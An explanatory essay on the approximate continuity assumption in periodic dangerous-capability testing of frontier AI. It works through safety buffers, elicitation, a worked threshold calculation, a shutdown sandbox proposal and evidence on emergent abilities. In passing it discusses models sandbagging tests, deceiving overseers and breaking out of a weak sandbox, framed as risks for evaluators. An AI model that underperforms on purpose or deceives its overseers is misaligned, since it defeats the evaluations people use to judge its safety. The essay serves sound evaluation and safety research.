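# The approximate continuity assumption in periodic AI capability testing

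## What periodic testing is and what the assumption says

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. They run these tests at intervals, often just before a release. Between full tests, they treat a model as safe if it scored low enough on the last one.

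Periodic testing is sound only if no model gains enough ability between two tests to become dangerous. Whether this can happen depends on how AI capability grows. In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out the assumption that it grows without large jumps, which they called approximate continuity. They meant jumps relative to the inputs to AI progress (computation, data, and research and development effort), not jumps over time.

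### Dangerous capability tests

A dangerous capability test measures how well a model does on tasks that stand in for a harmful one. Testers need stand-ins because they cannot run the harmful task itself, such as having an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a chatbot's help. The Google DeepMind paper on continuity, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes four forms of test: multiple-choice questions, open answers marked by a person, tasks the model carries out itself with software tools, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

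In biology the worry is "uplift", the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a trial from the summer of 2025, run with the research group Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, and followed their laboratory work for eight weeks. Models of the time scored highly on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But in the laboratory, the models did not substantially raise the number of novices who completed the complex procedures, though they probably helped people get further through the steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices who worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours, found substantial uplift,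 so whether a model looks dangerous can depend on which test is used to estimate real-world risk.

To test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, testers can give it a command line and other tools, point it at a practice system with known weaknesses, and record how far it gets on its own. Shah and colleagues prefer tests with milestones to pass-or-fail tests, because milestones show gradual improvement, while pass-or-fail results give a developer no warning before the first pass.

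A test of AI research can work the same way. The model might have to make a training program run faster, and the testers compare its result with that of a human engineer given the same number of hours. Google can also look at how much its models already speed up its own researchers, which is evidence an outside tester lacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it did find that models were automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

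### Why full tests come at intervals

Some tests are easy to run on every new version of a model. For example, a program can ask it a thousand multiple-choice questions overnight. But such questions mostly measure knowledge, and the biology trial shows that knowledge can be far from enough to complete a laboratory procedure.

Stronger evidence takes longer to gather. The trial needed eight weeks of laboratory work, plus time for recruitment and analysis. METR posted about it in February 2026. By then, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was three months old, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) had reported benchmark results for that model's successor. A developer that ran a new human trial for every version would keep falling behind its own releases.

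Expert time is the other limit on how often developers can test. Before anyone can write a test, specialists have to define the danger. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon. Someone must decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful, which they say takes an enormous amount of work. Experts then mark answers and interpret results. The frontier safety part of the Gemini 4 Argon report runs to about eighty pages and covers weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control, with independent outside testing in several of these areas. Shah and colleagues say that developers cannot run evaluations constantly in practice. Less demanding checks can cover part of the gap, and developers have their own rules for when a modified model needs full testing again.

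### One test cycle

The vocabulary for this comes largely from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published procedure for severe risks. Google issued version 3.1 in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

Google built the framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the cyber level, for instance, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the higher of two levels for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, and the distance between the two is the safety buffer.

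Suppose a developer could score a model's cyber ability from 0 to 100, though real tests rarely produce such a simple scale. Its specialists put the critical level at 80, and it sets the alert threshold at 60, which leaves a safety buffer of 20 points. It then runs early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a critical level. If the model scores 45, the developer goes ahead and plans the next full test. If the model scores 63, it hasn't reached the critical level but might before the next full test, so the developer studies it more closely and prepares safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' published terms, records a real case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber.

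The score of 45 is useful only if the testers tried hard to get the model to show its full capability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, more computation at the time of use, or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on chosen examples). Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, by up to twenty times with methods that included tool use and step-by-step reasoning. If elicitation is careless, a model whose true level is 70 could score 45.

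A developer can also express the buffer as an amount of progress. The crudest unit is the month. Another is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data so that different models can be compared on one scale. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations using that method has the same effective compute as a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations using the old one. Shah and colleagues report that developers use both units. The two are not interchangeable, because a six-month buffer covers a known amount of progress only while the inputs to AI grow at a known pace.

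### What approximate continuity says

In section 3.5 of the paper, Shah and colleagues assume that the general capabilities of AI will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" as developers put in more computation, data, and research and development effort. They expect no large discontinuous jumps in general capabilities with respect to these inputs, but they make no such assumption about progress in calendar time.

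That last point is easy to miss. Daniel Filan, who interviewed one of the paper's co-authors for his podcast, said he misunderstood the assumption when he first saw it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that cyber ability on the scale above rises by 5 points each time the inputs double. If the inputs double every six months, a model line gains 5 points in half a year. If AI systems then take over much of the research and the inputs double every month, it gains 30 points in half a year. The relationship between capability and inputs has not changed, so approximate continuity holds throughout. But a developer that still tests every six months could see a score of 55 at one test and 85 at the next, past both the alert threshold and the critical level.

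Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in capability with respect to time if models reach expert level in AI research. They argue that their assumption would still hold, because automated research effort is itself an input, and the leap in capability would follow a leap in that input. They add in a footnote that a drastic enough acceleration in capability relative to the inputs would count as a jump even without a literal break in the curve.

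The assumption lets a developer plan a limited distance ahead instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful models that might appear at any moment. The developer can extrapolate trends, build safeguards for the next few steps of scaling, and correct mistakes as they show up. The argument for the assumption draws on the history of other technologies and on benchmark results, but the assumption is not treated as certain.

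### The surprises it allows

The word "approximate" leaves room for sudden improvements, which Shah and colleagues accept on three conditions.

Under the assumption, a model should not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in a single jump. The authors concede that a moderately large jump can carry some risk, but the harms that concern them most depend on complex plans, which need reliable execution. For example, if a plan has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole plan about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. This argument is weaker if an attacker can retry failed steps or correct them by hand.

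Unexpected abilities must also be rare enough for a developer to handle at reasonable cost. The developer can launch a crash effort to contain one after it appears, but Shah and colleagues regard that as too expensive to be a general strategy.

Finally, a sudden gain must stay within a narrow capability, because the model's other weaknesses will then probably hold it back on real tasks. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at finding software flaws may still be poor at planning a long intrusion. This condition seems least reassuring for misuse, where a skilled human attacker can supply what the model lacks.

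The conditions come without numbers. How large is too large, and how many surprises a year are too many, remain matters of judgement.

### The older argument about jumps

Researchers were arguing about whether AI progress is continuous well before this paper. In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jan Kulveit called intuitions about continuity one of the main sources of disagreement over AI safety. His example is the disagreement between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued for continuous progress in 2018, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects more abrupt change. The two debated in late 2021 but resolved little of their disagreement.

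Whether progress is continuous affects, among other things, how useful testing is. If progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, such as a model that has begun to deceive its overseers but is still bad at it. Overseers can catch that model and slow or stop development. If progress comes in jumps, the last test before a jump is a poor guide to the system after it. Kulveit adds that continuity does not imply safety.

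He also distinguishes a break in a curve from a very steep stretch, though the two can look the same to someone who tests twice a year. One reader replied that the useful idea might be Lipschitz continuity, which means that a curve's steepness has an upper limit. This is closer to what a tester needs, and the footnote on drastic acceleration brings the DeepMind definition closer to it. Yudkowsky has argued that AI systems which improve AI could set off a feedback loop with much the same effect as a jump. Shah and colleagues agree that progress could be this abrupt over time, but not relative to inputs.

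### From two passages to one rule

In section 5.2.2 of the same paper, which covers safety buffers, Shah and colleagues explain that developers cannot test constantly, so they choose a test result that indicates a model is still one buffer away from the critical level. This should leave time to prepare safeguards. Shah and colleagues do not invoke approximate continuity there. In section 3.5, they say that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, but they do not set a test interval. The rule that a low score makes it safe to delay the next full test for a certain time, or until inputs grow by a certain amount, is therefore an inference from the two passages together.

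This is a natural inference, and Samuel Albanie, one of the authors, has come close to drawing it. In Filan's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, he describes a continuous assessment of safety buffers projected into the future, with tests and checks that become more frequent as progress speeds up. Filan objected that people need time to think, however fast the models improve. Albanie replied that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the shorter cycle could not be made safe.

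The two passages do not fit together exactly, though. Section 3.5 is about general capability, while each critical level concerns a particular danger, and the third condition permits narrow surprises such as a sudden gain in cyber skill alone. Shah and colleagues also rule out a leap from completely incapable to reliably capable, which is much larger than a buffer. In the example above, a model that rose from 55 to 82 in one step would cross the whole buffer between two tests without necessarily breaking the first condition, because it would not have started out incapable.

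## The argument from a low score to a safe interval

When a model scores below the alert threshold and its developer decides to wait until the next full test, the developer relies on several assumptions, including approximate continuity. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should publish such assumptions and defend each one. It lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. For periodic testing, most of these can be grouped into four premises. A developer that plans to keep building after an alert needs a fifth, about safeguards.

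1. The test measures the capability that matters for the harm in question.
2. Elicitation was adequate, so the score is close to what the model can really do.
3. The inputs to AI progress will grow by no more than a stated amount before the next full test.
4. Capability will follow those inputs at a roughly known rate, without a large jump.
5. If the next test raises an alert, the developer can have safeguards ready before its models reach the critical level.

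The developer uses premises 1 and 2 to conclude from the score that the model is below the critical level today. Premises 3 to 5 extend that conclusion to the next test and a little beyond it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the part of the argument that covers the present, using cyber attacks as its example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In the paper's example, the developer starts with a particular danger, such as a model that helps a non-expert perform like a cybersecurity apprentice when looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks to represent that danger, here "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that they brought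 out what the model can do. Each step has its own supporting claim, so a critic can accept the scores and still reject the choice of tasks.

### What goes wrong if a premise is false

A low score is not evidence of safety if the test measures the wrong capability. Barnett and Thiergart require that a model be unable to do the harmful task unless it can do the test task. This condition fails if a model can do the harmful task without the tested skill. The argument still holds if a model can pass the test but can't do the harmful task. For example, written biology tests proved easier than laboratory work, so a model that fails them is less of a concern.

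Goemans and colleagues warn that the choice of tasks can go wrong because testers under commercial pressure may prefer tasks the model does badly, and because skills may combine in ways that separate scores do not reveal. They suggest having outsiders review the tasks. They also suggest having people at each skill level attempt the tasks without AI, so that testers know what level of human skill a given score represents.

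The tasks also need to cover a suitable range of difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. If every task requires the critical level of capability, a model far below that level and a model just short of it can both score zero.

Poor elicitation produces the same low score as real inability, so Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. To rule out misuse, testers have to elicit more capability from the model than an attacker would, and they can give themselves advantages, such as using a copy without safety training and fine-tuning it. The danger of a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes is harder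 to rule out, because the model may be able to use abilities that no human tester found. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Fine-tuning is a partial check on sandbagging, because training a model on examples of success should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability. Goemans and colleagues add that a model could get around this only after a sudden and significant jump in capability, and they count smooth scaling trends as evidence against such a jump. The elicitation premise therefore depends partly on the continuity premise, and a single unexpected jump could undermine both.

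Developers have more control over the premise about inputs than over the others, because they decide how much computation to spend. But they also have to track other inputs. Barnett and Thiergart include architecture, data quality and training methods, and think tracking these may be feasible if the people who understand the changes have to report them honestly. If a developer counts raw computation instead of effective compute, a better method can make its inputs grow faster than it records. The next test then comes too late, even though capabilities have not jumped.

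Premise 4 requires a known rate of improvement as well as a smooth curve, because capability that rises smoothly but faster than expected can also cross the buffer between tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasters have no established record of predicting specific capabilities and may not have many more generations of models in which to build one.

Their paper on what evaluations can do also describes two ways the warning could fail. Danger may follow the warning signs sooner than expected, in which case more frequent tests would have helped. Or the two may appear together, perhaps because one underlying improvement produced both, and then more frequent tests may not help.

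Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot robustly justify assuming a sufficient gap between warning and danger. That seems too strong for some capabilities. As they note themselves, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. When capability is measured by task length, the order is close to guaranteed, because a model that can finish a week's job can usually finish an hour's job of the same kind. Evidence is still needed on how fast models move from the easier task to the harder one.

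If safeguards cannot be ready in time, the alert still warns the developer of the danger, but the developer must either stop or go ahead unprotected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related complaint about a company that tests again once it notices a material increase in performance. By the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too large for the company's safeguards to handle.

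A developer would learn of some of these failures much sooner than others. It can see from its own records that inputs are growing faster than forecast, and the next test will probably detect a jump. But a badly chosen task or weak elicitation can keep producing reassuring scores for years, because running the same test more often repeats the mistake.

Small doubts about each premise also add up. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but suggest that later work assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. If each of the five premises independently had a 95% chance of being true, all five would hold only about 77% of the time. In the remaining 23% of cases, the low score would no longer justify the wait, though harm would not necessarily follow.

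### Tested weights, later versions and successors

A developer that treats "the model" as safe until the next test may mean the weights it tested (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), a later version of the same model, or the next model. Google makes one judgment that covers more than one of these. If a model has reached none of the capability levels in Google's framework, the company deems the risk acceptable for both deployment and further development.

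The tested weights are fixed, so more training computation elsewhere cannot improve them. Only better elicitation can get more out of them. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task may pick up the rest from material in its prompt, without any training. An outsider who obtains the weights can also fine-tune them. This creates new weights, but it makes sense to count it as elicitation because it can cost little and the developer may have no control over it.

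A later version is the same model after more post-training, the training that follows the main run. A successor comes from a new main run. Growth in training inputs affects both, while better elicitation affects both and the tested weights as well. Nobody can test a successor before it exists, so any claim about it is a forecast from older models.

The presumption also does not hold for the same length of time in every case. A developer's next full test may be of a newer model, and a low score on that test is weak evidence of how the old weights will perform with new tools. People may go on using those weights for years while elicitation improves. Shah and colleagues note that a laboratory chooses when to deploy its own elicitation methods, but cannot control the timing if users discover one that works through the ordinary interface. Many users could then suddenly have access to capabilities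 that no safety test has covered.

### How large the buffer has to be

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google's framework 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because the company mentioned a safety buffer without describing it. The passage on alert thresholds in the later version 3.1 still doesn't give the buffer's size, but we can calculate one from the premises.

The argument starts with a score just under the alert threshold. The model's true level may be higher because of measurement error, and people may later get more out of it (an elicitation gain). By the next full test, the developer's models will have improved as their inputs grew. If that test raises an alert, the models may keep improving while the developer prepares safeguards. Capability may also jump above the trend at any point.

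In the worst case, each of these things happens at the full size the developer allowed for. The critical level must be out of reach even then, so the buffer has to cover the whole sum:

safety buffer ≥ measurement error + elicitation gain + growth over the test interval + growth over the response time + allowance for a jump

If the next score is also below the threshold, the developer can repeat the calculation from the new date. Barnett and Thiergart draw this as a series of overlapping ranges of further scaling. Each test covers one range, and the next test comes before that range ends. They show confidence decreasing along each range.

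Measurement error may vary with the level of danger being tested. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a test by its sensitivity, the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach a given level of danger. Testers are likely to use different tests for more severe dangers, so an error estimate from easy tasks may be too small near the alert threshold. A developer needs an error estimate for the range in which it will make its decision.

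The elicitation term covers improvements that the testers missed or that nobody had invented yet. Testers can follow what outsiders achieve with similar models, but some outsiders have reasons not to share their results. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend conservative thresholds, so that a gain in the real world is not automatically dangerous.

The jump term quantifies the "approximate" in approximate continuity. A developer that sets it at zero assumes that capability will never run ahead of the trend. Shah and colleagues want wider margins when progress is less predictable, and a larger jump term provides them. Between a low score and the moment when safeguards are ready, the term allows for one full-size surprise or several smaller ones that add up to it, so allowing for two full-size surprises would mean doubling the term.

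The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar list. It asks for a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the possibility that safeguards fail. The sum above has no term for failed safeguards because it stops once safeguards are in place and assumes they work. The chapter also asks companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A developer could do this by publishing its figure for each term and stating that the presumption ends if any figure is exceeded.

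### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose capability is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The critical level is 64 hours, and the length of task models can complete doubles every 4 months. The developer runs a full test every 4 months and needs 2 months to put safeguards in place.

These amounts are easiest to count in doublings. Growth is 1 doubling over the test interval and half a doubling over the response time. The developer allows half a doubling for measurement error, meaning the true length could be about 1.4 times the measured one. It also allows 1 doubling for better elicitation and 1 for a jump. The table uses the example of a model that scores just under 4 hours.

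| What is added | Doublings | Longest task possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the test | – | 4 hours |
| Measurement error | 0.5 | 5.7 hours |
| Elicitation gain | 1 | 11.3 hours |
| Growth over the interval | 1 | 22.6 hours |
| Growth over the response time | 0.5 | 32 hours |
| Jump | 1 | 64 hours |

The terms sum to 4 doublings. Halving 64 hours four times gives 4 hours, so that is where the alert threshold belongs.

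A threshold at one-sixteenth of the critical level allows for measurement error, elicitation and a jump, as well as for progress during the interval and the response time. On trend, a line of models would take 16 months to get from 4 hours to 64. The interval and the response time together last only 6 months, which leaves 10 months' worth of progress to cover the other three. A developer that allowed only for the interval and the response time would need a buffer of 1.5 doublings and would set the threshold at about 23 hours. A model that scored just under 23 hours could then pass the critical level through measurement error and better elicitation, without any further training.

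Each extra doubling in the sum halves the threshold. The threshold would fall to 2 hours if the developer allowed for a jump of 2 doublings instead of 1, and rise to 8 hours if it left the jump out. Testing every 2 months would remove half a doubling from the sum and raise the threshold to about 5.7 hours. Faster progress would increase the growth terms and lower the threshold.

If one error is smaller than its allowance, the unused part can also absorb a larger error elsewhere. Suppose the test was accurate and nobody finds a better way to use the model, but capability jumps by 2 doublings. Capability that started at 4 hours then reaches about 45 hours by the end of the response time, which is still below the critical level. Adding up worst cases may therefore be too strict. If the three uncertain terms were independent, a developer might combine them as engineers often combine independent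 errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives 1.5 doublings instead of 2.5, and a threshold of 8 hours.

But it is doubtful that these errors are independent. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a better elicitation method can cause a sudden improvement in the warning signs and the dangerous capability at once. When a test misses an ability because of weak prompting, others will also tend to find more of that ability later. The plain sum may count some gains twice, but it is the safer choice for a developer that does not know how its errors are related.

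The example also shows that much of the buffer is for models that do not exist yet. For the tested weights, the growth terms are zero. Weights that scored just under 4 hours could reach about 11 hours through measurement error and better elicitation, or 23 if the jump came from a new elicitation method. Even weights that scored 16 hours, well past the alert threshold, would reach only about 45 without such a jump. An alert at that score would mainly warn about later versions and successors.

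### When holding back a release is enough

The response term covers the time between an alert and working safeguards. If the only danger is that customers will misuse a new model, the developer can withhold it until the safeguards are ready. The model may pass the critical level in the meantime, but customers have no access to it. The response term is then no longer needed, and the threshold in the example rises to about 5.7 hours.

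If a developer ran a full test before every release, including updates, it could also drop the growth term for the interval, because no customer would use an untested model. Google commits to a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, but later versions need one only under certain conditions. For customer misuse, the presumption of safety therefore matters most for updates released without a full test.

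A model's weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, even before release, and someone who copies them also escapes the monitoring and access limits that the developer had planned. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a company can prevent misuse by not deploying a model, but only if nobody steals or leaks it. The relevant safeguard against theft is security, so the response term stays in the sum, and the response time is the time needed to secure the weights. Google makes the same distinction. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company requires safeguards on its use only for external deployment, but its conditions for further development still include adequate security for the weights.

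Internal use is another exception. A company's staff may already be running the model on its code and computers before the public release. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internally using a powerful model with the wrong goals could lead to loss of control. Delaying the release does not prevent this, so the developer must either stop using the model internally or keep the response term.

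Holding back the next model also leaves the current one in use. If a new technique takes a released model past the critical level, the developer has to add safeguards to it or withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, and that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released one offline. A developer that faces several of these routes to harm should work out the sum for each and use the lowest alert threshold.

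### Fair warning when there are many capabilities

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived at similar premises while studying a different problem. The paper examines the proposal to give an AI system the main goal of being switched off and useful work as its secondary goal. Developers would put the system in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with an off switch between them. A system that was becoming dangerous would break out of the weak sandbox and switch itself off.

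To work out when this would succeed, Conitzer describes each system by a "capabilities vector", a list with one number for each capability. He assumes that for every dangerous vector *c* there is another vector *a*, lower in every entry, for which four things are true:

- (a) Any system at *a* or above can break out of the weak sandbox.
- (b) Developers will at some point try a system *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
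- (c) System *b* will break out immediately and press the switch.
- (d) Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

If these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous system. To prove this by contradiction, suppose developers did build one, with vector *c*. They must have first tried a system with vector *b*, which would have switched itself off, so they would have stopped before they got to *c*. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof.

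The vector *a* corresponds to the alert threshold, and condition (b) serves the same purpose as the premises about inputs and continuity. Conitzer describes it as a need for "fair warning", meaning no large instantaneous jumps in capability. Condition (c) takes the place of elicitation, since a system that wants to be switched off has a reason to use its full ability. Condition (d) is stricter than the premise about safeguards because development stops at the alert, so the argument need not allow for growth during a response time.

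The theorem does not specify how far the vector *a* must be below *c*. The gap can be small, provided that developers test something in between. A developer that tests at intervals cannot guarantee this, so it needs the growth and jump terms to work out how large the gap must be.

In another respect, the vector is more realistic than a single scale, because it can represent uneven skills. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a model becomes dangerous for cyber attacks when it scores at least 80 both at finding software flaws and at planning, and that an alert requires 60 in both. A model that scores 90 for finding flaws and 40 for planning triggers no alert. If its successor scores 92 and 85, the successor is dangerous, and no model in between triggered an alert.

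Shah and colleagues' allowance for sudden narrow gains does not help here, because this gain removed the model's last weakness. A developer could guard against that by raising an alert as soon as either skill passes 60, but it would then have to investigate many models that are good at one skill and harmless overall.

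## Checking whether capability grows smoothly enough

A developer whose safety buffer allows for a jump of one doubling needs some reason to believe that larger jumps are rare. Shah and colleagues examine the history of other technologies, scores on broad benchmarks and single tasks, and arguments for a future discontinuity. They judge the evidence for approximate continuity to be "relatively robust".

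They most want to rule out a jump from guessing to over 90% on a task in one step of scaling. But a much smaller jump could cross a safety buffer, so their evidence must also be judged against smaller jumps.

### Jumps in other technologies

Companies spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers to improve general AI capability. Shah and colleagues argue that this much effort tends to make progress smoother. The research splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one of them need not raise overall capability much. If progress depends on solving all the problems together, the unsolved ones limit it. If one solution can substitute for another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less relative to its size than the individual contributions do. The sum of 100 equal and fully independent contributions varies only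 a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single one. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes later breakthroughs harder to find.

In 2021, Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. They documented several in which a single advance equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Grace considers such a jump in AI relatively unlikely because it took an extensive search to find these cases.

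A century is a very coarse unit for judging a safety buffer, though. In the worked example with a critical level of 64 hours, the buffer covered 16 months of progress. A jump equal to two years of progress would cross it, but would be far too small for a list of century-sized jumps.

The argument also applies only to things that people work hard to improve, such as general capability. Skill at hacking, or at helping with a bioweapon, may be a by-product of other training, without a large research effort to make its growth smooth. Shah and colleagues mention another exception, in which a new training technique has its own scaling law (a formula that relates performance to inputs) and starts well ahead of the old one. They consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

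### Predicting broad benchmarks

The main evidence on general capability comes from three studies published in 2024, all of models that are now old. In one, Owen extrapolated average scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to Shah and colleagues, the predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points when training computation grew tenfold. On the invented scale with an alert threshold of 60 and a critical level of 80, an error of that size would use up the entire buffer. A forecast over a single doubling should be more accurate because it extrapolates less far.

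Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, got much closer. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made their prediction in two steps. They first fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its training computation and the ratio of data to parameters. They then fitted a second curve from the loss *L* to the average error rate on a set of tasks:

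Err(*L*) = ε − *k* · exp(−γ*L*)

The constants ε, *k* and γ are fitted to the smaller models. They chained the two curves to predict the average error of their largest models on 17 tasks, using a twentieth of the computation that one of those models needed. The predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on which of three datasets the models were trained on.

Predictions for single tasks were less accurate. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, they were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. If a model got 25% of questions wrong, a prediction that was 80% off would be either 5% or 45%. The average is presumably easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others, which can't happen in a test for one dangerous capability.

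Even the prediction of the average depended on which models were included in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left one of the larger models out of the second fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen tasks on which a small model already beat chance by at least 10 points, which excludes the tasks most likely to produce a surprise. They report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their results. They did not study post-training.

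Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families, all trained by other people. They collected the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks and looked for the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, this combination rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

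They then used the top three combinations to predict performance on harder tasks, assuming that success follows an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. The method worked on four tasks that earlier researchers had singled out for sudden gains, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents from the scores of models that did much worse. In May 2024 the team registered forecasts for models that did not exist yet, and by September those forecasts had held up against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

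Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest support for continuity, because it covers tasks that had looked unpredictable and includes forecasts made in advance. But the smooth relationship is between one set of scores and another. Ruan and colleagues predicted the same tasks much less accurately from raw training computation, because some model families turn computation into capability more efficiently than others. If a developer moves to a more efficient recipe, capability could therefore jump relative to computation without jumping relative to benchmark scores.

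Ruan and colleagues convert a model's benchmark scores into a form of effective compute, which is the amount of computation a model from the Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. A tester could plot scores on dangerous tasks against that figure. But because the conversion requires benchmark scores, it can only show what to expect from a model that already exists.

### Sudden gains on single tasks

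*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known evidence against smooth progress. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. GPT-3's score on a set of simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The score of Google's LaMDA also rose sharply, at about 10²³. An appendix to the paper lists 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

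In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the significant architectural changes they had suggested, after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Testers should therefore be cautious when experts give a deep technical reason why a model lacks a dangerous skill, since that explanation may be wrong.

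Shah and colleagues reply that sudden gains are rarely dramatic. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. After searching the literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90%. They describe two:

- GPT-3 made such a jump on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, when training computation grew more than tenfold.
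- GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find problems that larger models handle badly. Going by outside estimates, it had about ten times the training computation of GPT-3.5.

The first half of that reply should do little to reassure a tester, since a gain of 50 points would cross most buffers. The computation matters more, because a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, and a developer that tested at every doubling would have had about three chances to catch the rise if it was spread out. Results from two models are not enough to tell whether it was. Ruan and colleagues make the same point about the older studies, in which as few as five models might span many orders of magnitude. A steep but smooth curve looks like a break when the points are that far apart.

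### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo instead attributed many reported jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric", in an abstract that *Emergence* quotes.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. The table shows an invented series of models, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

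| Model | Each step right | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 15% | 0.04% |
| B | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| C | 92% | 66% | 19% |
| D | 96% | 82% | 44% |
| E | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| F | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A tester who uses only the 20-step task sees scores near zero for models A and B, then 44% two models later. But per-step accuracy rose most between A and B, when the 20-step score hardly changed. A 5-step version of the task would have given a clear warning at model B.

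Gadre and colleagues quote a formula from Schaeffer's team that works the same way. The error rate on an answer of length ℓ is about 1 − PP^(−ℓ), where PP is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. Here 1/PP corresponds to *p*.

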